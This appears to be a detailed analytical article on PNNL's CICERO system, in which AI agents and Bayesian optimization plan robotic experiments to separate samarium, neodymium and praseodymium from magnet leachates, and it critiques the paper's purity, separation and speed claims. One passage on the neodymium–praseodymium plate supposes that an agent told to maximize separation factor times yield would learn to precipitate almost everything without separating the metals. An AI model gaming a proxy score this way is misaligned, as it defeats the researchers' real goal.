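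The separation factor also equals the share of the samarium that precipitated divided by the share of the cobalt that did. At a factor of 20, a recipe that recovers all the samarium also precipitates only 5% of the cobalt. The product is still 15% cobalt because the leachate held more than three times as many cobalt atoms as samarium atoms. Reaching 99% purity would require a separation factor of about 350.

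### How Bayesian optimization predicts a result

Testing every combination of 100 doses of each chemical would take more than 100 plates. Bayesian optimization avoids most of that work by predicting the results of untested combinations.

SciLink's optimization agent uses a Gaussian process, the usual model for this purpose. For any combination of doses, tested or not, it gives a predicted purity and an uncertainty. It assumes that similar doses give similar results, and a formula called a kernel defines "similar". Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, give a common example, the squared exponential kernel. For a single chemical it is

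k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² ÷ 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are two doses, s is the typical variation in purity, and ℓ is the lengthscale, the difference in dose over which purity changes noticeably. With two chemicals, each has its own lengthscale. The software estimates s and the lengthscales from the data.

The prediction for an untested dose x then has a mean and a variance:

μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

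σ²(x) = s² − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

The symbols mean the following:

- **y** is the list of measured purities, and m is the purity the model expects before it has any results.
- **k** lists the similarity between x and each tested well (ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the multiplication gives one number).
- **K** is a table of the similarities between every pair of tested wells.
- **σₙ²** is the variance of the measurement error. The identity matrix I adds it to each well's own entry in the table.

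The mean starts at m and moves up or down according to the results from the tested wells, with nearby wells counting most. The inverse, written ⁻¹, prevents double counting when several tested wells are close together. The noise term limits the influence of any one odd measurement.

A case with one tested well is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the model predicts 40% purity before any test, with s at 20 percentage points, a lengthscale of 20 mM and no measurement error. The tested well has 50 mM of bicarbonate and gives 80% purity.

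| Dose to predict | Similarity to the tested well (k ÷ s²) | Predicted purity | Uncertainty (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mM | 1.00 | 80% | 0 |
| 60 mM | 0.88 | 75% | 9 |
| 70 mM | 0.61 | 64% | 16 |
| 90 mM | 0.14 | 45% | 20 |

Close to the tested well, the prediction stays near 80% with little uncertainty. At 90 mM, that well's result has almost no effect on the prediction, which moves back toward the model's starting estimate.

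### How it chooses the next experiment

The software needs a rule for turning predictions into a choice. Always testing the highest predicted purity would keep the search near wells that have already done well, and always testing the most uncertain point would waste wells on poor conditions. A selection rule, or acquisition function, balances the two. One widely used rule is expected improvement:

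EI(x) = (μ − τ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − τ) ÷ σ

τ is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. The score is the average gain over τ, counting any outcome that doesn't beat τ as zero.

Suppose the best purity so far is 85%, and the model predicts 88 ± 2 for one candidate and 82 ± 12 for another. For the first candidate, z is 1.5 and the score is 3 × 0.933 + 2 × 0.130 = 3.1. For the second, z is −0.25 and the score is −3 × 0.401 + 12 × 0.387 = 3.4. Expected improvement picks the second because it could turn out much better than 85%, even though it will probably turn out worse.

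Other rules can reverse the decision, as a comparison of four that Ngo and colleagues describe makes clear.

| Rule | What it scores | 88 ± 2 | 82 ± 12 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Predicted purity | 88 | 82 | First |
| Probability of improvement | Chance of beating 85% | 93% | 40% | First |
| Expected improvement | Average gain over 85% | 3.1 | 3.4 | Second |
| Upper confidence bound | Prediction plus one σ | 90 | 94 | Second |

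Ritchhart and colleagues don't name the rule they used in the paper or the text of the supplementary information, but they plot its scores for both samarium rounds. An accompanying data file stores the details along with the agent's recommendations. SciLink's documentation lists no default rule either. In its sample code, the user supplies the data, the range of each input, the quantity to improve and the number of experiments, and the agent chooses the rule.

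### Choosing a whole plate at once

Neighboring doses have similar scores, so filling the 96 wells with the 96 highest-scoring experiments would test many nearly identical doses. Batch versions of the rules score a set of experiments together. Batch expected improvement scores a set by the gain expected from its best experiment, so a near-copy of an experiment already in the set adds little.

The disadvantage of a batch is that the software can't learn from the first well before choosing the second. Slautin and Kalinin (2026), in *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints*, simulated this trade-off for three-metal alloys. One strategy chose each composition separately, and the other chose 15 at a time along a line. Each strategy made 150 measurements in each of 50 runs. When a sample took as long in a batch as on its own, choosing one at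 a time worked better throughout. It kept its lead until a batch sample took about 60–70% as long as a separate one. At 30%, batches worked better.

CICERO is far below that range. Suppose washing and the overnight acid treatment take 16 hours for any number of wells, and ICP-MS takes three minutes per well. A full plate then averages 13 minutes per well, about 1% of the time a single well would take alone. Slautin and Kalinin's threshold is only a rough guide here, because they tested how well each strategy mapped the whole range of compositions rather than how well it found the best one. But 1% is low enough that running full plates is clearly the right choice.

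### What the language model did

In most Bayesian optimization software, a person chooses the model and selection rule beforehand. SciLink gives much of that job to a language model that can read images. The language model inspects diagnostic plots, the saved record of earlier rounds and the remaining budget, and adjusts the strategy, for example by exploring less as results accumulate. The Gaussian process still makes the numerical predictions.

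The samarium trial made little use of this flexibility because it had no third plate. The agent's strategy affected only one batch, and the agent had no later rounds in which to change it.

The researchers then gave the Planning Agent a file of the suggested doses and asked for another grid, with ranges that "reflect the bayesian values and clustering". The robot tested this grid, which might not have included the suggested doses themselves. In effect, Bayesian optimization picked out a promising rectangle of doses, and the Planning Agent spread 96 wells evenly across it.

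The grid was easy to program and made the results easy to read. But the robot can put any mixture in any well, so the team could have run the suggested points directly. That would have been a better test of the optimization agent.

In the journal version, Ritchhart and colleagues write that the agent "opted for" the second round, but the published prompt opens with the researchers saying they wanted one. They also present the three trials as a sign that language models combined with Bayesian optimization can go beyond a single goal that a person sets in advance. The samarium trial only weakly supports this, because the agent had one measure to improve, purity, and people advised on the target. SciLink can pursue several goals at once, so a later trial could include yield or the cost of chemicals.

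### The second plate

The 85th percentile of purity rose from about 40% to 89%, so about 14 wells on the second plate had a samarium purity of at least 89%. No well in the first round reached that level if 85.0% was the best result. A purity of 89% corresponds to a separation factor of about 29.

Purity in the best well improved much less than the percentile did. It rose from 85.0% to at least 89%, though the text doesn't give the highest purity on the second plate. At 89%, the share of cobalt in the solid falls by about a quarter, from 15% to 11%. That is useful, but the product would need further purification before anyone could make new magnets from it.

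Ritchhart and colleagues also report narrower confidence intervals for the high-purity conditions. This was almost certain to happen, because under the variance formula each new result reduces the uncertainty near it, and the second plate added 96 results in a small area.

The yield for this round looks misprinted in both the preprint ("92>99 %") and the journal version ("92 > 99%"). It most likely means that yields ranged from 92% to more than 99%. If so, making the product purer didn't lower the yield.

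The other is the sodium hydroxide range, which both versions print as 0.27–0.675 mM. To reach 0.27 mM in a 400-microliter well, the robot would have to add about 0.1 microliters of the 1 M stock solution, a fiftieth of the smallest volume its pipettes can handle. Moles per liter doesn't work as the unit either, because the highest dose would take 270 microliters of stock and the well has room for only 200 besides the leachate.

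A range of 27–67.5 mM would fit. It corresponds to about 11–27 microliters of stock, and a researcher's comment on the robot script describes the volumes of both reagents as small. The script should show which range was used. Until someone corrects the figure, a chemist can't repeat the recipe from the paper alone.

The bicarbonate range, 20–80 mM, makes chemical sense. If all the samarium dissolved and the team did not dilute the leachate, each well held about 22 mM of samarium, which needs about 34 mM of carbonate, so the doses ran from too little to more than enough. The team probably diluted the leachate first, which would lower the requirement.

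### How much of the gain came from Bayesian optimization

The rise from 40% to 89% is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because almost any sensible way of narrowing the search would have raised the 85th percentile. The first plate deliberately included conditions that were likely to fail, and the second concentrated on a region that had already worked.

An invented example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose the 14 best wells on the first plate had purities spread evenly from 40% to 85%. If a second plate spread 96 wells over those 14 wells' conditions, its 85th percentile would be about 78%. That would account for more than three quarters of the reported rise, although no well would beat the best one on the first plate.

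If the sodium hydroxide range was 27–67.5 mM, the second plate's search area was only about 5% of the first's, and an evenly spaced first grid would have had about four wells there. A chemist looking at a color map of the first results might well have chosen a similar region. With only two doses to vary, all the results fit on one chart, so Bayesian optimization has less of an advantage over a person than it would with five or six variables.

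PNNL didn't run a second plate designed by any method other than Bayesian optimization. A fair comparison would use the same first-round results to design four plates: one by Bayesian optimization, one with a finer grid around the best well, one with random doses within the promising region, and one by a chemist who hadn't seen the software's suggestions. Running four plates is a modest amount of work for a laboratory with this equipment. The team could then repeat the best few recipes from each plate and compare their purity and yield.

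Ritchhart and colleagues write that their result beats other precipitation methods by a few percentage points, citing the paper by Uysal and others. They don't specify whether they mean purity or yield, and a difference that small could come from the starting material. The PNNL team used new magnets of a single grade, while the title of the earlier paper refers to waste magnets.

Bayesian optimization is still a reasonable choice, because a Gaussian process suits a problem with two continuous doses and a couple of hundred results. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* says that classical versions scale poorly to large datasets and handle molecules and genetic sequences badly, but neither weakness applies here.

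### Do language models improve Bayesian optimization?

Nobody has published a comparison of SciLink's agent with the same Gaussian process run on fixed settings. Controlled studies of other systems from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a language model can help, but that the benefit depends heavily on which part of the work it does.

The experiment by Ngo and colleagues comes closest to CICERO. Before each test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of CICERO's model, chose one of 12 selection rules based on a short text summary of the remaining budget, the progress so far and the Gaussian process's settings. The researchers ran the experiment ten times on each of 30 mathematical functions and 20 tasks in tuning machine-learning programs. They measured regret, the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one, added up over the run.

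Averaged across the problems, regret was 9.7% lower than with the best fixed rule and 54.7% lower than with the best method in which a language model made the numerical predictions. This supports SciLink's design, in which the language model chooses the strategy and the Gaussian process makes the numerical predictions.

However, the gain was fragile. The full system averaged 1.21 and expected improvement alone averaged 1.34, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score and higher scores are worse. Ngo and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one at a time.

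| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.21 |
| Expected improvement, no language model | 1.34 |
| Without the remaining budget | 1.40 |
| Without the Gaussian process's settings | 1.50 |
| Without the distance to the nearest earlier test | 1.50 |
| Without the instruction to avoid rules that weren't working | 1.92 |

Every reduced version did worse than plain expected improvement. Without the last instruction, the model kept choosing rules that had already failed. PNNL's agent reads plots as well as data and has a different prompt, so the full system's good result does not necessarily apply to it. The model in this study also had 50 or 100 chances to change its strategy in each run.

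In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues gave the language model more control. Their agent, Sara, can narrow the search range, override the software's suggestion or redefine the goal partway through. Without background knowledge of the problem, Sara only matched good standard software. It did better when the researchers gave it relevant knowledge in ordinary language.

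That result suggests that a language model could have helped most with samarium by considering why the high-bicarbonate wells had turned pink, which the Gaussian process couldn't do. Knowledge of chemistry went into choosing bicarbonate and the first range of doses, but the second-round prompt passed along the suggested doses and included no request for chemical reasoning about them.

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) gives the most reason for skepticism. The researchers tested agents that chose experiments directly, without a statistical model. The agents had to find genes that affect a cell in a particular way when switched off. They chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and received existing measurements instead of results from new experiments. In some runs, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's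 outcome.

Shuffling the results made almost no difference. On one dataset, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 of the genes it was searching for when given real results and 79.4 when given shuffled ones. The agents evidently relied on prior knowledge of the genes and learned little from the experiments.

Gupta and colleagues report that classical methods consistently beat the agents, but the results in their tables are less one-sided. The strongest classical method overall was linear UCB, which is simpler than the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process beat the agent based on Llama 3.1 on only two of the five gene datasets. A hybrid method did well on most of the gene datasets. It used the language model to propose a few promising genes and ordinary code to fill the batch with similar ones. Replacing the model's proposals with random ones cut the number of hits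 on every dataset, in some cases by more than half.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones appear to make better use of results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on planning experiments to identify which of several mechanisms explains a chemical reaction. Gemini identified the mechanism more often than a Bayesian optimization method did, but less often than a reference method that could simulate the reactions and refit the candidate mechanisms before each choice. The comparison with Bayesian optimization somewhat favors Gemini, because the standard method looks for the best result and isn't designed to distinguish between explanations.

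CICERO needs to choose whole batches, and *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) states in its title that language models do this well. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares Bayesian optimization with AI agents on a real but very simple task, mixing colors to a formula. PNNL could run a similar comparison on its samarium leachate by having the Gaussian process alone, the language model alone and the two together each design a plate from the first-round data.

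## Neodymium and praseodymium from iron magnets: an easy separation and a hard one

The leachate from the neodymium-iron-boron magnets held more than five iron atoms for every atom of neodymium or praseodymium. One plate of experiments was enough to find a recipe that leaves nearly all the iron behind. A second plate, aimed at separating neodymium from praseodymium, made little headway. Neither round used Bayesian optimization. (As before, the calculations here are not in the paper unless the text attributes them to the team.)

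### Why oxalate leaves the iron dissolved

An oxalate ion carries two negative charges and a dissolved rare earth ion carries three positive ones, so three oxalates combine with two rare earth atoms:

2 Nd³⁺ + 3 C₂O₄²⁻ → Nd₂(C₂O₄)₃

Iron also forms a solid with oxalate, but it dissolves far more readily. *Recovery of Rare Earth Elements from the Leaching Solutions of Spent NdFeB* (Klemettinen, Adamski and colleagues, 2023) lists the solubility products of both compounds. The table shows estimates, based on these values, of how much free oxalate each metal needs before it starts to precipitate from PNNL's leachate.

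| | Neodymium | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the leachate | 0.165 moles per liter | 1.11 moles per liter |
| Solubility product | 1.08 × 10⁻³³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| How the solubility product is defined | (neodymium)² × (oxalate)³ | iron × oxalate |
| Free oxalate needed | 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ moles per liter | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles per liter |

Iron needs more than 8,000 times as much free oxalate as neodymium to start precipitating. Even after 99% of the neodymium has precipitated, the rest needs only about 1/400 as much as iron does. The leachate is too concentrated for these figures to be exact, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that neodymium precipitates first.

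Acid lowers the amount of free oxalate because each oxalate ion can pick up two hydrogen ions. Half the molecules have released their first hydrogen ion at pH 1.0, and half have released their second at pH 4.2 (Han, 2020, *Characteristics of Precipitation of Rare Earth Elements with Various Precipitants*). At pH 1, therefore, only about one oxalate in 3,000 is free. That is still plenty to precipitate the rare earths, and the lower concentration makes iron less likely to precipitate.

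The separation also depends on the iron's charge. The table assumes that each iron ion has two positive charges. An ion with three can bind up to three oxalates in a complex that stays dissolved, so it uses up the reagent but doesn't contaminate the product. Klemettinen and colleagues found only the doubly charged form in their fresh leachates. When they converted it to the triply charged form with hydrogen peroxide, the first portions of oxalic acid produced no solid. They eventually recovered 99.2% of the neodymium from the sulfuric acid leachate, and the iron concentration hardly changed.

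The rare earths in PNNL's leachate need about 0.31 moles of oxalate per liter. If all the iron were triply charged and each ion bound the maximum of three oxalates, the iron would tie up another 3.3 moles per liter, more than ten times as much. The team doesn't report the iron's charge. Air can oxidize iron to the triply charged form, so a recycler whose leachate had stood in the air for a few weeks might need much more oxalate than PNNL did.

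### Oxalate and hydroxide on the same plate

Sodium oxalate clearly beat sodium hydroxide on the first plate, as Ritchhart and colleagues report.

| | Sodium oxalate | Sodium hydroxide, low doses | Sodium hydroxide, high doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of rare earths | 93% | 26% | Not given |
| Separation from iron | Factor of about 200 over a wide range of doses | "Reasonable" | Poor, with a lot of iron in the solid |

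At low doses, acid left over from the leaching would have neutralized the hydroxide almost at once. The team suggests that the rare earths precipitated as double salts with sulfate. If so, the precipitation needed only the sodium from the sodium hydroxide, and sodium sulfate might have worked just as well. Recyclers already use double sulfates to recover rare earths from magnets, so it would have been sensible to test sodium sulfate in a few wells.

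Higher doses neutralize the acid, and then iron becomes a problem in either form. Triply charged iron turns into solid hydroxide at around pH 2, long before the rare earths do. Doubly charged iron stays dissolved until about pH 6, too close to the pH at which the rare earths solidify for a clean separation. The solids on the hydroxide side were orange, the color of triply charged iron, but the iron in the leachate could have been in either form, because doubly charged iron oxidizes quickly in air once the liquid is alkaline.

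The team gives the purity of the oxalate product as more than 99%. Elsewhere in the paper, purity means the share of metal atoms, but a separation factor of 200 gives a lower figure on that basis:

- The leachate held 0.207 moles of the two rare earths and 1.11 moles of iron per liter, a ratio of 0.186.
- Multiplying by 200 gives a ratio of 37.3 in the solid.
- The purity is then 37.3 ÷ 38.3, or about 97%.

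The same solid is 99% rare earths by mass, because a neodymium atom weighs 2.6 times as much as an iron atom. A purity of 99% by atoms would require a separation factor of about 530. Either the best wells had separation factors much higher than 200, or the team quoted this purity by mass.

The remaining iron may have come from liquid trapped in the solid rather than from precipitation. A yield of 93% and a factor of 200 mean that about 0.5% of the iron reached the product. If a tenth of the liquid remains after each spin in the centrifuge, one rinse would leave 1% of the iron and two rinses 0.1%, so trapped liquid could account for all of it. Trapped liquid would also explain why the factor stayed near 200 over a wide range of doses. In that case, an extra rinse would improve the purity more than any change in the chemistry.

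Klemettinen and colleagues had used this recipe three years earlier. They dissolved magnets from discarded computer hard drives in sulfuric acid of the same strength and added oxalic acid. They tested several doses, measured against the amount the reaction requires.

| Oxalic acid added | Rare earths recovered, sulfuric acid leachate | Rare earths recovered, hydrochloric acid leachate |
|---|---|---|
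| Exact requirement | 93% | 66% |
| 20% extra | 97% | 79% |
| 40% extra | 98% | 89% |

With 40% extra reagent, about 7% of the iron also left the sulfuric acid leachate, so they recommended stopping at 20%. The choice of leaching acid mattered more than the extra reagent, which suggests that a recycler using hydrochloric acid would need a different dose from the one in PNNL's recipe.

PNNL's evidence on purity is stronger because the team measured the metals in the solids. Klemettinen and colleagues inferred purity mainly from what remained in the liquid, and a 2% error in the iron reading would change their result considerably. However, they used real scrap magnets, while PNNL used new ones.

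The agent chose sodium oxalate over oxalic acid, but sodium oxalate dissolves so poorly that each liter of leachate needs about a liter of reagent solution. Oxalic acid is roughly three times as soluble and adds no new metal to the liquid. Klemettinen and colleagues also point out that the acidic liquid left after using oxalic acid could dissolve more magnets.

### Why neodymium and praseodymium stay together

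For more than 40 years, chemists believed that neodymium and praseodymium were a single element, which they called didymium, until Carl Auer von Welsbach separated the two in 1885. They are neighbors in the periodic table and differ by one electron, which sits in an inner shell and takes almost no part in chemical bonds. Both normally form ions with three positive charges, and the ions differ in radius by less than 1%, so a reagent that precipitates one will precipitate the other at nearly the same concentration.

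*Rare Earth Extraction from NdFeB Magnet Using a Closed-Loop Acid Process* describes a process that used oxalic acid to recover 99% of the neodymium and 97% of the praseodymium from a magnet. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a separation factor of 1.02, which means there was practically no separation between the two elements.

For the second plate, PNNL's agent kept oxalate and added acid or base to vary the pH. Ritchhart and colleagues report a separation factor of up to 1.35 in favor of neodymium. The factor depended strongly on the oxalate dose and only weakly on pH. According to the supplementary information, the best values came at low oxalate doses, where the yield was much lower. The team doesn't describe how it got the rare earths back into solution after removing the iron, which anyone repeating the work would need to know.

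The conflict between separation and yield follows from the way the solid grows. *Predicting the Logarithmic Distribution Factors for Coprecipitation into an Organic Salt* (2020) tested a rule that chemists had already applied to pairs of rare earth oxalates in the 1950s. Each new layer on a grain is in balance with the liquid around it, but the next layer then buries it, and its composition no longer changes. The early layers take slightly more neodymium than praseodymium. This leaves the liquid poorer in neodymium, so later layers contain less of it. As a formula:

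ln(share of neodymium left in the liquid) = λ × ln(share of praseodymium left in the liquid)

Here λ measures the preference of each fresh layer for neodymium. If λ is 1.35 for PNNL's liquid, the rule predicts the following.

| Praseodymium precipitated | Neodymium precipitated | Separation factor | Neodymium's share of the pair in the solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 1.33 | 84% |
| 50% | 61% | 1.22 | 83% |
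| 90% | 96% | 1.06 | 81% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 1.01 | 80% |

The leachate started at 80%, so a high-yield recipe barely changes the mixture. Nobody has checked whether PNNL's wells follow the rule exactly, but the team saw the same trend. The weak effect of pH also makes sense, because acid ties up oxalate and so reduces the precipitation of both metals almost equally.

Uneven mixing may have reduced the separation. In the 2020 experiments, a chemical that slowly breaks down in water released the oxalate evenly throughout each flask over about a week. A robot that injects ready-made oxalate creates patches where both metals precipitate together. A slower release might raise the separation factor, but waiting a week for each plate would make CICERO much slower.

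The team used the separation factor multiplied by the yield as a rough stand-in for economic value, but the results from this plate show a flaw in that score. Under the rule above, a recipe that precipitates almost everything scores about 1.0, while the recipe with the best separation scores less than 0.2. An agent told to maximize this score would learn to precipitate almost everything rather than separate the metals.

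### What a factor of 1.35 achieves

A separation factor multiplies the ratio of the two metals. The leachate held 3.94 neodymium atoms for every praseodymium atom. One pass at 1.35 raises the ratio to 5.32, which takes neodymium from about 80% of the pair to 84%. Repeating the process multiplies the ratio by 1.35 each time, so the number of passes needed is

n = ln(target ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ ln(separation factor)

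For 99% neodymium the target ratio is 99, which gives ln(99 ÷ 3.94) ÷ ln(1.35) = 10.7, or 11 passes.

| Passes | Neodymium's share of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 11 | 99% |

These are ideal passes, in which the factor stays at its best value. By the layer rule, that happens only when very little of the metal precipitates. If each pass instead precipitates half of the neodymium, the factor falls to about 1.25, the number of passes rises to 15, and only one neodymium atom in about 33,000 reaches the final product. A working process would have to send the leftover liquid from each pass back to an earlier one. It would also have to redissolve the solid at each pass, which is slow and uses more chemicals.

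Industry avoids the solids by using solvent extraction. An operator mixes the water-based rare earth solution with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a compound that binds one metal slightly more strongly than the other. The two liquids then settle into layers. Plants link many of these stages and run the liquids through them in opposite directions, so any metals that one stage fails to separate go on to the next.

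Lyon (2016), in *Separation of Adjacent Rare Earth Elements Using Solvent Extraction*, describes neodymium and praseodymium as one of the hardest pairs of rare earths to separate. In a laboratory test with the standard industrial extractant, PC88A, Lyon produced neodymium of more than 99% purity from a mixture of 75% neodymium and 25% praseodymium. The test used 12 stages of scrubbing, in which a neodymium solution displaces praseodymium from the oily extractant, so some of the neodymium has to go back into the process.

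Larger outputs or higher purities take more equipment. *Thu nhận neodim tinh khiết qui mô pilot từ hỗn hợp đi-đim*, a Vietnamese pilot study, reports about 50 kilograms of 99% neodymium concentrate from a system with 100 stages of extraction and scrubbing and 20 more to recover the metal from the oily liquid. The system took 80 hours to reach steady operation. *Flowsheet design and modelling for high purity praseodymium and neodymium* (Zulkifli, Shoparwe and colleagues, 2026) simulates a plant for Malaysian clay that would bring each product to 99.99% purity. Separating neodymium from praseodymium took 62 stages at a separation factor of 1.70, while easier separations in the same plant took as few as 16.

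Ritchhart and colleagues call a separation factor of 1.35 "competitive" for a single round, which is generous. The number of stages depends on the logarithm of the factor, so a process at 1.35 needs almost 1.8 times as many as one at 1.70, and the solid must also be dissolved after each stage. The result is respectable for one day's plate of experiments with a cheap chemical, but it isn't a practical route to pure neodymium.

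### Magnets can use the mixture

Magnet makers often don't need neodymium and praseodymium separated. The magnets that PNNL dissolved contained both, in a ratio of about four to one, so a recycler who separated them would have to mix them again to make the same alloy.

The market also treats neodymium and praseodymium as one product. MP Materials' *Neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide* advertises the mixed oxide for magnets in orders of 10 to 1,000 metric tons, and S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) treats it as a single commodity. In July 2026, USA Rare Earth said it had made commercial-grade mixed oxide at a Colorado plant that gets 30% of its feedstock from recycled magnet scrap, according to S&P Global's *USA Rare Earth produces dysprosium, NdPr from recycled magnets* (2026). In separate work, researchers at PNNL and Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a solvent extraction process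 that also keeps the two elements together, according to Ames National Laboratory's *Enhanced REE separations using dual neutral extractant approach*.

In 2016, Lyon cited industry interest in high-purity neodymium and put the usual purity for magnets at 99–99.9%, though some finished magnets contained neodymium of only 96% purity. A single pass at 1.35 falls well short of even 96%, but the first plate's product is already close to the 75:25 mixture that Lyon describes as a commercial product. Buyers would still want the oxalate heated to convert it to an oxide, and they might object to the remaining iron.

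### Who set the second goal

In the journal version, the results section credits the researchers with the second goal, but the conclusion credits the agent. The preprint credits only the researchers, so the team added the more flattering account later.

The printed prompt mostly supports the first account, but it describes the impurities in the neodymium only as "other trace elements" and never mentions praseodymium. The researchers' wording therefore treated praseodymium as an impurity, although the agent's economic screening had identified it as a main target alongside neodymium.

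| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Compare oxalate with hydroxide in the first round | The agent |
| Run a second round | The researchers |
| Purify the neodymium further | The researchers |
| Treat praseodymium as the main impurity | Unclear: the prompt doesn't name it, but the researchers say they asked for this |
| Continue with oxalate instead of hydroxide | The agent, when asked to compare them |
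| Vary the pH as well as the oxalate dose | The agent |

Even if the agent identified praseodymium without help, this was a small step. Praseodymium made up a fifth of the neodymium and praseodymium combined, while iron was only a few percent of the solid, so anyone asked to purify the neodymium would have started with the praseodymium.

The agent contributed the method. It read the first results correctly, dropped the weaker chemical and added a second variable to test, which is useful work that a chemist could reasonably delegate. Choosing the goal requires judging whether a purer product would be worth more than the mixture, and the paper reports no comparison of the two prices by the agent or the team. PNNL says in its press release that the AI evaluated the data for any necessary refinements, but in this trial people decided that a refinement was necessary and what it should achieve.

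A fairer test would be to give the agent the first-round results and current prices, and ask whether a second round is worth running and for what purpose. For a customer who makes magnets, a good answer might be to add a little more oxalate to recover some of the missing 7%. At the 2025 average price of $69 a kilogram for mixed oxide, that 7% is worth about 17 cents per liter of leachate.

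## Whether the work takes days instead of months

The speed claim comes in several versions, which measure different things.

| Claim | Source | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Agents planned 96 experiments "within a day" | PNNL's press release | Months of analysis and preparation |
| It takes days to develop a method for isolating one element | Nakouzi, in the press release | "Months or years" |
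| It takes days to optimize a separation | Ritchhart and colleagues, journal abstract | "Months and years" |
| The team explored the conditions "nearly autonomously" in about three days | Ritchhart and colleagues, results | Nothing |

The one-day and three-day figures come from work the team did, but the months and years are estimates, and Ritchhart and colleagues cite no source for them. They also did not time a human team on the same task.

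### From "development" to "optimization"

In the preprint's abstract, Ritchhart and colleagues wrote that CICERO speeds up the "development" of separations. In the journal version, they changed "development" to "optimization" and added that the experiments were not meant to develop new knowledge or design state-of-the-art materials.

The new wording is more accurate. Developing a separation can include discovering the chemistry, testing it in larger tanks and fixing the problems that arise there, which could easily take years. CICERO picked a known reaction and found good doses for a particular liquid, as the team intended. Because feedstocks vary so much, a quick way to adjust a known method would be useful even if it never produced new chemistry.

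However, the narrowed claim keeps the original comparison with "months and years". Developing a separation could plausibly take years, but that is a long time to spend adjusting the dose of sodium hydroxide. In the press release, Nakouzi still refers to "developing an effective method".

### What the three days include

The sentence about three days comes at the end of the paragraph on neodymium magnets. It could refer to the second neodymium plate, to both neodymium plates or to all three trials. The table lists the steps for the neodymium trial. (The estimates in this section are not in the paper unless the text attributes them to the team.)

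| Step | Time | Within the three days? |
|---|---|---|
| Demagnetizing and milling | 3 hours, plus heating and cooling | No |
| Dissolving the powder in acid | 3 days | No |
| First analysis of the liquid | A night in nitric acid, then ICP-MS | Probably not |
| First plan | Up to a day | Unclear |
| First plate: mixing and washing | Not reported, probably a few hours | Probably |
| First plate: dissolving the solids | Overnight | Probably |
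| First plate: ICP-MS | About 3–5 hours at a typical rate | Probably |
| Second plate | The same steps again | Yes |

Two plates can barely fit into three days. The team could mix and wash the first plate on Monday and leave it in acid overnight. On Tuesday it could measure the results, then plan and mix the second plate, which it could measure on Wednesday. Someone also had to get the rare earths back into solution between the plates. The three trials used five plates in total, or 480 samples, which would need 16 to 24 hours for the ICP-MS measurements alone, so the three days probably cover only one liquid.

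Even with the time to dissolve the magnets included, the totals are in days rather than months. The neodymium recipe took about eight or nine days, starting from the solid magnet. The samarium recipe would have taken about as long, since those magnets also spent 72 hours in acid. The Oklahoma water needed no dissolving and only one plate, so four days is a reasonable guess.

A chemist working by hand would also have to dissolve the magnets and analyze the liquid, so leaving out those steps inflates the speedup ratio without changing the number of days saved. If the experiments take a chemist 60 days and CICERO three, CICERO looks 20 times as fast. If the omitted steps add five days to each, the totals are 65 days and eight, and CICERO is about eight times as fast.

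The largest omission is the few months that the team spent building the workflow. If that took 90 days, it comes to 30 days for each of the three liquids tested so far, but it would be less than a day each over 100 liquids. Building the workflow makes sense for a laboratory that expects a steady supply of new feedstocks, but a company with one waste stream might be better off hiring a chemist.

The CICERO team also doesn't report how many hours of human labor the work took, though it does report which steps people carried out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robots in research, recommends counting the work that people do before, during and after an automated campaign. Reporting only the unattended running time can hide much of that work.

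*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete record of a different AI agent, which ran a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor. How long that campaign took depends on what one counts. It lasted five days and eight hours from start to finish, but the equipment was in use for 34 of those hours, and the agent's own computing took two hours and 16 minutes. Most of the remaining time was nights and a stop of almost two days to prepare hardware.

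### Where the months would come from

How long the manual work takes depends mostly on how many trials the chemist runs at once.

| How the chemist works | 96 trials | 192 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One trial per working day | About 4.5 months | About 9 months |
| 12 test tubes per working day | 8 working days | 16 working days |
| A full 96-well plate at a time | About 2 days | About 3 days |

A chemist who runs trials in parallel in a rack of test tubes can finish the same number in two or three weeks. The comparison with "months" holds if the chemist finishes one trial before starting the next, but few chemists would work that way when every sample has to sit in acid overnight.

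Real projects run longer than this because people have other work, instruments have waiting lists, and a chemist has to read the literature before choosing a reagent. Nakouzi's estimate of months or years may well be typical of such projects. But CICERO removes only some of these delays. It doesn't shorten the wait for the mass spectrometer, for example. A chemist also wouldn't have started from nothing, because Klemettinen and colleagues had already published the oxalate recipe for neodymium magnets.

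### Three possible sources of speed

CICERO could save time by running 96 experiments in parallel, planning them faster or choosing better ones. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* warns against crediting one part of a system for gains that came from another, and recommends testing each part by comparing the system with a baseline that differs only in that part.

A chemist with the same robot would get the full advantage of running experiments in parallel. Much of that advantage doesn't require a robot, because a person with an eight-channel pipette can fill a 96-well plate by hand in an afternoon. The robot mainly saves labor and prevents mistakes in a complicated layout.

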